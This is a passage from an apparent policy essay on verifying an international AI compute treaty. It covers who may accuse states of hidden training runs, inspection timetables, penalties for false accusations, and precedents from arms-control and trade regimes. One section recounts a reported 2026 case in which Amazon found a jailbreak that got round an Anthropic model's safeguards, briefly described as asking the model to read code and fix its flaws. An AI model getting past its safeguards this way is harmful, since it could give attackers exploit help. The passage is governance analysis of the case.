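| Inspectors enter, if A waits for the explanation | Day 15; 2.6×10^25 FLOP | Day 7; 1.2×10^25 FLOP |
| Inspectors enter, if A requests an inspection at once | Day 5; 8.6×10^24 FLOP | Day 2; 3.5×10^24 FLOP |

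Both timetables are too slow for the 14-hour run, but either could interrupt a run to 10^26 FLOP, which would end on day 58, if A complained early enough. If A waited for B's explanation, it would have to complain within about 42 days of the run's start under the chemical rules, or 50 days under the AI draft, for inspectors to get inside before the run ended. The chemical convention's 60-day wait for a special conference session would end two days after the run, even if the wait began on the run's first day.

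Those deadlines matter less if the building is undeclared. Fifty thousand chips fill about 6,250 servers weighing roughly 800 tonnes in total. B could hardly remove them in a few days unnoticed, and inspectors would only have to count them.

A state that complains about a declared building would need the logs and model weights, which an operator can delete within minutes of hearing about the complaint. Asking for an explanation first, as courtesy normally requires, would give the accused state five or ten days to remove the evidence. An AI treaty should therefore oblige an accused state to preserve its records from the moment a complaint arrives, and treat any later deletion as a breach in itself.

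### Why governments should be the accusers

The best argument for giving states the right to complain is that some of them can gather intelligence by intercepting messages, photographing sites and recruiting agents. No treaty agency has similar capabilities. Scher and colleagues considered an agency that would gather its own intelligence and concluded that it would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch each other.

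One state can file a complaint using intelligence that another state gathered. In July 2025 Ukraine asked the governing body of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for an investigation into Russia's use of banned chemicals at the front. Its request followed statements by Dutch and German intelligence agencies that they had evidence of widespread use, according to CBW Magazine (2025). Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, said his office would monitor the front more closely, but invited Ukraine to discuss the proposal with other members, a majority of whom might have to support it. Under a similar AI treaty, a country reluctant to confront a suspected violator could pass its evidence to one that was willing.

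A false accusation also hurts the government that makes it. In 1993 the United States claimed that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors opened its containers in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. The United States was embarrassed but did not apologise, and as a superpower it could easily bear the embarrassment. Smaller states depend more on other governments' goodwill, so they have better reason to check their facts first.

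Finally, governments seem to accept accusations from other governments more readily than from international officials. The clearest example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), where only a member can bring a case, and members have brought more than 600 since 1995. The WTO's secretariat helps to review members' trade policies, but the reviews don't judge whether a policy breaks the rules. A government accused by another government can negotiate a settlement or bring a complaint in return, but it can't do either with an international official.

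A less flattering explanation for this preference is that governments want the power to complain to rest with those who rarely use it. The trade figures count against this explanation, but the record of the chemical convention fits it fairly well. The two treaties differ in who notices a breach.

### Whether a training run has victims

Xinyuan Dai's *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002) explains why some treaties can leave detection to the victims of a breach. It draws on research about how the US Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to report agencies that harm them, rather than inspecting every agency itself. Victims of a treaty breach can detect it with little effort only if they can see its effect and tell who caused it.

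Under many treaties only a government can bring a case, so detecting a violation is not enough. Dai also asks whether the victims' government wants to protect them. She uses the answers to explain who monitors compliance in five areas.

| Area | Victims of a breach | Can they detect it cheaply? | Will their government act? | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Producers in other countries | Yes | Usually | Firms notice, and governments complain |
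| Nuclear weapons | Other states | No | Yes | The IAEA |
| International Monetary Fund loans | Creditor governments | No | Yes | The fund's staff |
| Human rights | The offending state's own citizens | Yes | No | Victims and campaign groups |
| Environment | Often people in several countries | Seldom | Often not | Mainly campaign groups |

An exporter whose goods are stuck at a border immediately knows there is a problem and which government is responsible. An undeclared training run has no such effect on outsiders. Dai classes the build-up of arms as a hidden breach for the same reason, and notes that South Africa hid 20 years of nuclear activity from the public.

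Harm may become visible when somebody uses the model, but by then the training is over and the victims may not know whose model it was. Hugging Face detected the July break-in itself but needed OpenAI's records to learn who was behind it.

Of those who might be harmed by a violation, rival developers are the most likely to learn of it in time. A competitor may hear that a company in State B has hired a team of training specialists or bought an unexplained number of chips, and it has a commercial reason to investigate. It would be unlikely to learn of a 14-hour training run before the run ended, but it might well hear rumours of one lasting 58 days. The surest sign would be a new model much better than State B's declared computing could produce, but that would appear only after the training. A competitor would also gain from a false accusation.

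An AI treaty therefore belongs with the nuclear one in Dai's scheme, because other states badly want to know about a breach but cannot easily find out. In Dai's theory, they can either watch one another or pay an agency to watch for all of them, and the agency becomes the more efficient choice as membership grows. Two great powers could manage by watching each other, but in a treaty with 30 or 190 members, most governments would have almost no evidence on which to base a complaint, even though they had the right to make one.

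Dai explains which arrangements cost-conscious governments tend to choose, and she doesn't claim that these catch the most cheating. Her account also helps explain why well-informed states stay silent. She notes that a firm that documents a trade violation bears the expense while its whole industry shares the benefit. Similarly, a state that accuses B faces B's retaliation alone, although every member benefits if the run stops. Joint complaints, like the one by 45 states over Navalny, spread that burden among the complainants.

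### An agency with sensors and no right to accuse

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for shared monitoring to make up for differences in what governments can detect on their own. Its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network, planned at 337 stations and laboratories, that monitors the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. The staff send members the data and their analysis but don't judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The treaty leaves that to states, and only a state may request an on-site inspection.

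A state may base its request on the network's data, on its own national technical means (satellites, intercepted signals and similar sources), or on both. National material must come from methods consistent with international law. During the negotiations, several governments, including China, were wary of letting other countries' intelligence count as grounds for an inspection. The treaty allows 48 hours to reply to a clarification request. The executive council must decide on an inspection within 96 hours, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. State B's cluster could perform about 10^25 FLOP in six days.

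This division of labour would have two advantages in an AI treaty. A country with no spy satellites would see the same readings as the United States, so it could complain without relying on an ally to share intelligence. The agency would never have to accuse a powerful member that pays much of its budget.

The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But no state has yet been able to request an inspection under the treaty, because it has not entered into force. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification.

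The sensors that detect nuclear tests would be harder to copy than the rules. Stations in one country can pick up a test in another because a large underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so the agency would need instruments inside data centres, and host governments would have to consent to them. It would have no instruments at the undeclared sites that worry other states most.

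Developers would also object to sharing records of their chips' activity with every member. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but does not guarantee other parties the same access. Those parties could still complain, but they would have less information than the United States and China, the two countries they would be most likely to complain about.

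If a meter at a declared site detected a banned run, the agency could only circulate the reading and wait for a government to complain.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, made the only complaint to the Council under the Biological Weapons Convention. In March 2022, soon after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States rejected the charge, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

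The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a violation can consult the other members under Article V, or complain to the Security Council under Article VI and supply its evidence. Russia tried consultation first. According to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022), eighty-nine states attended a formal meeting in Geneva in September but reached no consensus on whether Russia's allegations had merit.

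On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council that Ukraine and the United States had not given the "necessary explanations", according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022). It also circulated a 310-page dossier and a draft resolution. The Las Vegas Sun reported that the resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate. Russia would therefore have sat on the commission with the United States, one of the countries it was accusing. The commission was to report by 30 November, and its results would then have gone to the convention's review conference in Geneva, according to the United Nations press account.

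When the Council voted on 2 November, only China joined Russia in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (2022). France, Britain and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. Mexico's delegate argued that Russia had not provided credible evidence. India wanted such matters dealt with under the convention's own provisions and through consultation, according to *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (2022), published by its Permanent Mission to the UN. In footage from UNifeed's *UN / Ukraine Biological Weapons* (2022), Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, blamed Western countries for derailing the negotiations and called them "simply fearful" of such a commission.

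As a complainant, Russia could not use its veto to get the nine votes that a resolution needs. Even with nine votes, the draft would have failed because three permanent members voted against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully, but the Council has ignored that rule for decades, and neither Russia nor the United States abstained.

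The veto did protect Russia from being investigated in return, a risk that other accusers run. If Ukraine had lodged its own complaint under Article VI, Russia could have blocked the investigation. The risk of a counter-complaint is supposed to make states hesitate to accuse their equals, but a permanent member can accuse others without that risk. If an AI treaty sent complaints straight to the Security Council, the United States and China could accuse any country, but neither could get the other investigated.

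The ten abstaining governments also had to judge a dossier compiled by a country at war with one of the states it accused, and no neutral inspector had examined its claims. Under rules like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Russia could have requested an inspection of the Ukrainian laboratories without first winning a vote. Inspectors would then have checked the allegation on site, and the agency's council would have had to consider whether Russia had abused its right to request an inspection.

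## Accusations made for commercial advantage

Russia's complaint about the Ukrainian laboratories seems to have served a political purpose, but a government could also accuse another to help its own companies. The accusation can help them even if inspectors find nothing. If State A alleges that a company in State B is secretly training a banned model, the company's customers may move to a supplier that isn't under threat of being shut down. Other governments may hold back export licences for chips the company has ordered. If B stops the training run while the case is open, A's developers gain time to catch up or pull ahead. Inspectors will also see how the company built its cluster, and that information would be valuable to its competitors.

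### Imports that fall before a ruling

The best measurements of this effect come from anti-dumping law. Dumping means selling goods abroad for less than they sell for at home or cost to make. In the United States, companies that compete with such imports can ask the government to investigate. If the Commerce Department finds dumping and a separate commission finds that it harmed the American industry, importers must pay an extra duty. A case usually takes about a year, but partway through, importers must start paying deposits towards a duty whose final size nobody knows, so some buy elsewhere.

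Economists measured how US antidumping investigations affected imports, using the timing and outcome of every investigation of a manufactured product between 1980 and 1985. While it was under way, a typical investigation cut imports by about half as much as duties would have been expected to. When foreign firms promised to stop dumping and the government suspended the case in return, imports fell about as much as they would have under duties. The results also suggested that some industries filed mainly to get an investigation, with little hope of a duty.

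Later research used quarterly data to measure how often foreign suppliers stopped selling a product to the United States. Anti-dumping cases raised that rate by more than half, and the effect was much larger in the early phases of a case than after the final ruling.

These figures don't transfer directly to AI. Petitioners often file after a surge in imports, part of which might have faded anyway, and importers fear an anti-dumping case because the government often imposes a duty. Customers would have less to fear from an accusation if the treaty body seldom found a breach. But the trade record does show that companies will use a legal procedure for its side effects when they risk little by losing.

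### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a report by Amazon about one of Anthropic's AI models led to a government order within about a day. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic, and no treaty was involved.

Anthropic had released Fable 5, the general-use version of a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, on 9 June. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to selected partners for defensive work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and he did so the same day. This account comes from people familiar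 with Amazon. The company has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any competed with Anthropic.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes and offered no details beyond a "national security threat". The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable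 way to check users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

They also disagree about how serious the finding was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. It also said that Fable had written code to exploit a flaw in one case, and that every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but two outside specialists also questioned how serious the finding was. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that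 ordinary defenders ask. GeekWire reported that Andrew Morris of GreyNoise Intelligence had told the Wall Street Journal that the results were "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic later trained a filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before, so the accusation still affected customers after the government had dropped the order.

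#### What is known about motive

Amazon had a great deal to lose from harming Anthropic. GeekWire puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion since 2023, with as much as $20 billion more planned. In an April filing, Amazon valued its stake at about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and investors have since more than doubled their valuation of Anthropic. A separate Fortune (2026) article attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. The order came while Anthropic was preparing to go public, which Semafor described as adding to the pressure on the company.

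Amazon may have had commercial motives for raising concerns about Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Why Would Amazon's CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?* points out that Anthropic had reportedly committed $200 billion to Google's cloud services, which compete with Amazon's, and that Amazon is developing its own AI agent for finding software flaws. But the article concedes that a competitive motive makes little sense given the size of Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and it offers no evidence of one. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. That is consistent with sincere concern, though someone with a commercial motive could have said the same.

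The government had its own reasons to act. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. After Anthropic widened access to Mythos, and before Fable's release, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Nolan (2026) lists concern about unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the order. Amazon's report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

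Even after reporters had interviewed people on every side, they could still only guess at the accuser's motive. A treaty body that had to prove a commercial motive before it could dismiss or punish a complaint would rarely succeed. It could more easily test the accuser's evidence, because it would not have to decide why the accuser came forward.

Rasser (2026) makes a similar point about American law in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He thinks an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity towards Anthropic, but his argument doesn't depend on that suspicion. He argues that even a sound technical case needs a better process than taking one technology company's word over another's. It remains unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims before the order.

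Anthropic is now drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. A neutral body could have applied the first test in June by repeating Amazon's prompts on other public models, probably within hours. But the companies writing the scale compete with one another, so a treaty body should check their scores before adopting them.

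The order did harm that lasted beyond the 18 days. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus warns that measures of this kind could damage its reputation with customers and investors regardless of the outcome. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence of how many customers left. But it shows that a company may have to keep telling investors about an accusation after the accuser has stopped pursuing it.

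### Copied models and suspect chips

American and Chinese companies have strong reasons to accuse each other, and since 2025 they and their governments have done so repeatedly. One dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers.

In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models in breach of its terms of use. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence", but little of it became public. DeepSeek later denied training its R1 model on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text written by OpenAI's models, which is difficult for any developer to avoid.

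In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, saying that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Only Anthropic holds the full account records, so outsiders can't easily check the figures. Anthropic also argued that the findings strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, and such restrictions would hold back the companies it was accusing. In April the White House science office accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing rejected the charge.

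In the other dispute, the accusation came from China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Washington for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any. In October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Huawei and other Chinese chip makers gained from that fall. American export controls explain much of it, so the effect of the accusation alone cannot be isolated.

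The US government has also tried to steer buyers away from a competitor. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

An AI treaty would give both kinds of accusation more force. Distillation could explain why a company in State B has a model that looks too capable for the computing it declared. Copying a rival's model this way may break a contract or a law without breaking a limit on training compute, but companies in State A would have an incentive to present it as a hidden training run. A treaty agency would also want to use location-reporting chips, which Beijing has objected to. A government could denounce the agency's monitoring hardware as spyware and refuse to install it, and so help its own chip makers.

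### Testing the safeguards on State B

Suppose State A alleges a secret run in the 50,000-chip building, but the chips are actually serving customers. State B still shuts the cluster down for 18 days, as long as the American order lasted. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the shutdown costs $2.4 million a day, or about $43 million in total, not counting customers who leave for good.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its executive council consider whether a state that abused its right to an inspection should pay some or all of the cost. Inspecting one building might cost $1 million. If A's companies gain what B's company loses, a $1 million bill, which A's government would pay, will hardly discourage them. If the council identified one abuse in ten, the charge would have to be about $430 million to make a false accusation unprofitable.

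The nuclear test-ban treaty has a stronger penalty. If its council rejects an inspection request as frivolous or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the council. In the example, A could get round a suspension by passing its allegation to an ally, but a state with few allies would not have that option. Suspending A would also silence one of the few governments with satellites good enough to detect the next real violation. Under the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States or China would have to consent to its own suspension.

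Managed access protects B's secrets. Under the chemical weapons rules, the inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose a sample of buildings to enter. In an undeclared AI data centre, B could cover its networking equipment while inspectors counted the servers, but it could not hide the number of chips, which a competitor would also like to know. In a declared data centre, inspectors would need to know what the chips had been doing, and logging off the computers would hide that. B would then need a confidential check, such as compute accounting.

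Staff can also leak secrets they remember. The chemical agency's employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Five years is probably long enough in AI, because training methods age quickly. But the draft by Scher and colleagues says inspectors tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement, then undermines this rule by letting the United States and China see everything the technical body receives. If B were France, the United States and China, home to its developers' two largest competitors, could receive details that a French company had shown to inspectors in confidence, without any employee leaking them.

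Under the same draft, both sides must approve the inspectors, who come from lists prepared in advance, so B could reject an engineer who had recently worked for a competitor. The rule could leave very few candidates, because many people able to recognise a disguised training run will have worked for one of the companies involved. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that only hundreds are critical to frontier development. If the lists are empty when a complaint arrives, B can delay the inspection by objecting to names.

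The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one state's territory, a number the council can change by consensus. The cap limits what false accusations can cost B. If every inspection stopped the cluster for a day, 20 of them would cost $48 million, still a large sum for an innocent company. But inspections count toward the cap no matter which state requests them. A could use up B's quota with weak allegations, and another state with a well-founded complaint would then have to wait until January or persuade the council to raise the limit. B could also use up its own quota by asking a friendly government to request inspections of empty warehouses, though the council would have to approve each one.

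Annual inspection quotas suit a treaty between two countries better than one with many members. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles at first allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year. Because there were only two parties, limiting how many inspections one side received also limited how many the other could request. A treaty with many members needs a separate limit on requests, perhaps two a year by any one state against any other, with an exception if an earlier inspection found a problem.

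Confidential filing would reduce the damage to B's reputation. The accuser would give its evidence to the agency, and customers would hear nothing unless inspectors found a problem. Confidentiality would work best for a brief inspection that left the cluster running. Nobody could have kept the June order quiet, because users lost the models within hours. A company that sells shares may also have to tell investors about a serious investigation. The accuser can also leak the complaint, so the treaty should treat a leak traced to the accuser as evidence of abuse. A secret case is easier to suppress, so the agency should publish at least the case's existence and outcome after a fixed period, such as 60 days.

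Neither MIRI draft states the rule that would have given the most protection in June, that nobody has to stop work until someone neutral has examined the evidence. In the running example, the rule would spare B's customers any loss if B were innocent and do little harm if B were guilty. Under the faster AI timetable, inspectors could enter on the second day, too late to keep a real secret run below the ban's threshold but long before it reached 10^26 FLOP.

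### Penalties and honest complaints

A penalty that discourages false accusations may discourage true ones too, to a degree that depends on what the council treats as abuse. In the table's scenario, the council fines one in ten accusers whose inspections find nothing, at $430 million each. The honest accuser believes there is an even chance that B is cheating, and inspectors would detect cheating four times in five. The dishonest accuser knows that B is innocent.

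| | Honest accuser | Dishonest accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that inspectors find nothing | 60% | 100% |
| Chance of a penalty | 6% | 10% |
| Expected cost of complaining | $26 million | $43 million |

The honest accuser faces three-fifths of the dishonest accuser's expected cost without the commercial gain, and most governments in that position would keep quiet.

The penalty would better distinguish honest accusers from dishonest ones if it required proof of bad faith beyond a failed inspection. If the council wrongly penalised only one in a hundred honest accusers whose inspections found nothing, their expected cost would drop to about $2.6 million. An accuser would show bad faith by forging documents, hiding a known innocent explanation or passing inspection data to a company. The test would still be hard on a state whose evidence came from a secret source, because refusing to reveal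 the source could look like hiding a fabrication. The agency could let that state show the evidence to a few cleared officials.

Past treaties offer little evidence about how strongly penalties deter unfounded accusations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can be charged for an abusive request for a challenge inspection, but no state has ever requested one. Diplomatic caution may explain that at least as well as fear of the charge. In American anti-dumping law, petitioners pay their lawyers but face no penalty for losing, and industries file often.

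In AI complaints, companies would press for a case and a government would decide whether to risk a diplomatic quarrel by bringing it. Heavy fines for false accusations would make governments more cautious without much affecting the companies that lobby them. It would be better to keep penalties modest, reserve them for proven bad faith, and rely mainly on rules that make false accusations less profitable.

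### Whether agencies and thresholds escape the problem

An agency with the right to accuse would have no sales to gain, but companies could still try to influence it. The American government was not a competitor of Anthropic in June, yet it acted after a company's report. An AI agency would receive similar tips. The reporting channels proposed by Scher and colleagues may be anonymous, so a rival could use them without risking its reputation. However, the agency could check a tip quietly before any government made it public. Rasser wants an American review body that is protected against capture by industry and applies the same process to every developer. Unless an AI agency had such protections, a company could lobby it much as it now lobbies its own government.

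If crossing a threshold opened a case automatically, no one could open one for commercial advantage, so companies would instead try to influence the negotiations over where to set the threshold. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would rule out any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model trained with about 5×10^24 FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so companies that already owned models above the limit could keep selling them, while newcomers could not legally train equivalents. Established developers would therefore gain from a low limit. The United States and China, where most of them are based, would control the council that could later change it.

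That bias would at least be visible before anyone signed and would apply equally to every newcomer, whereas a false accusation harms one company at a time its rival chooses.

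## An agency acting on its own monitoring

The IAEA is the easiest agency to use in judging how well an agency can bring cases by itself, because it has the longest record of raising them against its own members. According to Trevor Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), it had by then more experience of noncompliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, drew on the agency's reports and on interviews, including some with officials who had disagreed over the cases he describes.

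### What "shall" requires

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires inspectors to report noncompliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it must call on the state to correct it and report it to the Security Council, the General Assembly and the agency's members. The article uses "shall" for each step. Taken literally, these rules would send a case from inspectors to the Council without anyone deciding whether to refer it, unless the Board concluded that no breach had occurred.

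Some specialists think the Board must report a breach once it has found one. VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, reads the Statute this way, as does New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, which stresses that the wording is mandatory. Others cite the safeguards agreements that states sign with the IAEA under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under those agreements, the Board "may" make the reports described in Article XII.C if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has diverted no nuclear material. Findlay sees this as a deliberate step away from an automatic process.

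The two texts need not conflict. "Shall" can apply when the Board has found noncompliance, and "may" when it has found only that the agency can't rule out a diversion. But neither text sets a deadline, so the Board can delay a report it is required to make. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2005, and again in 2025, it accepted that the Statute required a report to the Council but put off deciding on the report's timing and content. The Council waited more than four months for the report in the first case and almost 15 months in the second.

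Article III.B.4 of the Statute provides another route to the Council by requiring the agency to notify the Council of questions within the Council's competence that arise from the agency's work. Findlay suggests that this could suit a case with strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence. An AI treaty could usefully copy the provision, because a secretariat that found signs of a dangerous training run might need to warn the Council before anyone could prove whose run it was.

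### Who makes the finding

Under the Statute, inspectors determine whether a state is complying. In practice they try to resolve a problem on site, and report it to Vienna if they can't. Analysts there combine the inspectors' results with satellite images, published research and intelligence from member states. The head of the safeguards department decides whether the matter is serious enough to refer to the Director General, who can raise it privately with the government concerned or take it to the Board.

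Inspectors and the Director General use judgement in deciding whether to pursue a case. In North Korea's case, inspectors found a difference of only 60 grams between the nuclear material the country had reported and what their own work indicated it had. The agency's staff normally count a difference as a discrepancy only when it reaches 100 grams. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to tell the Director General anyway because North Korea had been evasive, and his colleagues agreed after considerable debate. Hans Blix, then Director General, asked for a special inspection of two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and the Board found it in noncompliance on 1 April.

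Directors General used the word "non-compliance" in their early reports. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, asked the agency's lawyers whether he had to use it for Iran. They said he could decide whether, when and in what words to report a breach. He wrote "breach" instead, and later said he had not wanted to prejudice the Board. The staff have avoided "non-compliance" ever since, which leaves governments to decide whether a state is in non-compliance.

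Staff can also trigger a response without alleging a breach. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan. He made clear that he was not accusing either government of breaking its agreement. Both came under political pressure, agreed to extra safeguards, and had satisfied the agency within nine months. Inspectors can be far more confident that they cannot verify something than that a state is cheating, and a government can respond to a finding of the first kind without admitting guilt.

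### Eight cases, two without a finding

Between 1991 and 2011 the IAEA's staff brought eight states' breaches to the Board, which found six of them in noncompliance.

| State and year of the Board's decision | How the activity came to light | Director General's wording | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspections ordered by the Security Council after the Gulf War | Noncompliance | Finding; the Council already had the case |
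| Romania, 1992 | A new government disclosed its predecessor's work | Noncompliance, in an oral report | Chair's statement; report to the Council for information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | The agency's own measurements | Noncompliance | Finding; report to the Council |
| Libya, 2004 | Libya's announcement, after secret talks with Britain and the United States | Breach | Finding; report for information only |
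| South Korea, 2004 | South Korea's own declaration | Failures to report | Chair's statement; no finding |
| Egypt, 2005 | Agency staff reading scientific papers | Repeated failures to report | Chair's statement; no finding |
| Iran, 2005 | An opposition group and American intelligence | Breach | Finding; report to the Council in 2006 |
| Syria, 2011 | Israeli and American intelligence | "Very likely" an undeclared reactor | Finding; report to the Council |

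Only two of the eight cases, North Korea's and Egypt's, began with the agency's own work. Its inspectors were much better at establishing the facts once somebody had told them where to look.

Critics who accuse the Board of favouritism cite the cases of South Korea and Egypt. South Korean scientists secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, and separated plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said it had not known about the experiments. It had refused the agency's requests to visit a laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003. ElBaradei called the failures a matter of "serious concern", and the Board's chair repeated the phrase and noted that little material was involved. In Egypt, inspectors followed up on published papers and found undeclared work, some of it 40 years old.

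Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department at the time, thinks both decisions set unfortunate precedents. Goldschmidt (2009), *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, sets out the steps that Article XII.C requires, including a formal finding by the Board. He attributes the South Korean decision partly to politics. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against a report to the Council, and the US ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting.

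There is also an innocent explanation, since both governments cooperated and neither seemed to be building a bomb. The record doesn't show which explanation is right, because the Board has never defined noncompliance. An AI treaty could reduce this difficulty by stating how small or old a breach must be for the council to close the case without a finding.

Findlay concludes that the Board should take responsibility for declaring a state in noncompliance, and that the staff should supply accurate evidence with the necessary caveats. He doesn't think anyone can make the process "machine-like and automatic", because the hard cases are ambiguous. He also wants the agency to publish its annual report on how well each state meets its obligations, so that problems too small for a finding of noncompliance remain visible.

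Several officials and governments objected to the restraint that Findlay praises. Australia argued that by avoiding the word "non-compliance" over Iran, the staff had let politics into a technical judgement. Heinonen complained that postponing reports gave guilty governments time to fix the problem. Findlay's division of labour works if the Board is willing to act on an honest report. If two governments controlled the council, as they would at first under the AI agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the council could ignore a purely factual report about either of them, so the staff would need a way to share it with other parties.

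A Director General's power to go to the Board can also work as a private threat. Around 2008 Egypt's ambassador sent ElBaradei a letter accusing the agency of incompetence or ill intent. ElBaradei told him to withdraw it or he would give the Board a detailed account of the incompetence his staff had to deal with in Egypt. A conciliatory letter arrived within days. This was efficient, but other members couldn't judge whether ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, had been too hard or too easy on Egypt.

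### Iran, 2002 to 2006

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The United States had reportedly already briefed the agency, and other governments had been passing on suspicions since the early 1990s. The group's information was specific and public enough for the agency to act on.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
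|---|---|---|
| Opposition group's disclosure | 14 August 2002 | |
| ElBaradei and inspectors visit Iran | Late February 2003 | About 6 months |
| First written report to the Board | 6 June 2003 | About 3½ months |
| Report that Iran had breached its obligations | 10 November 2003 | About 5 months |
| Board finds Iran in noncompliance | 24 September 2005 | About 22½ months |
| Board votes to report Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | About 4½ months |

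The process took about 42 months. The staff needed 15 months to visit, investigate and report breaches, including six months spent waiting for a visit that Iran had agreed to hold in October 2002. Governments took the other 27 months. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the press conference.

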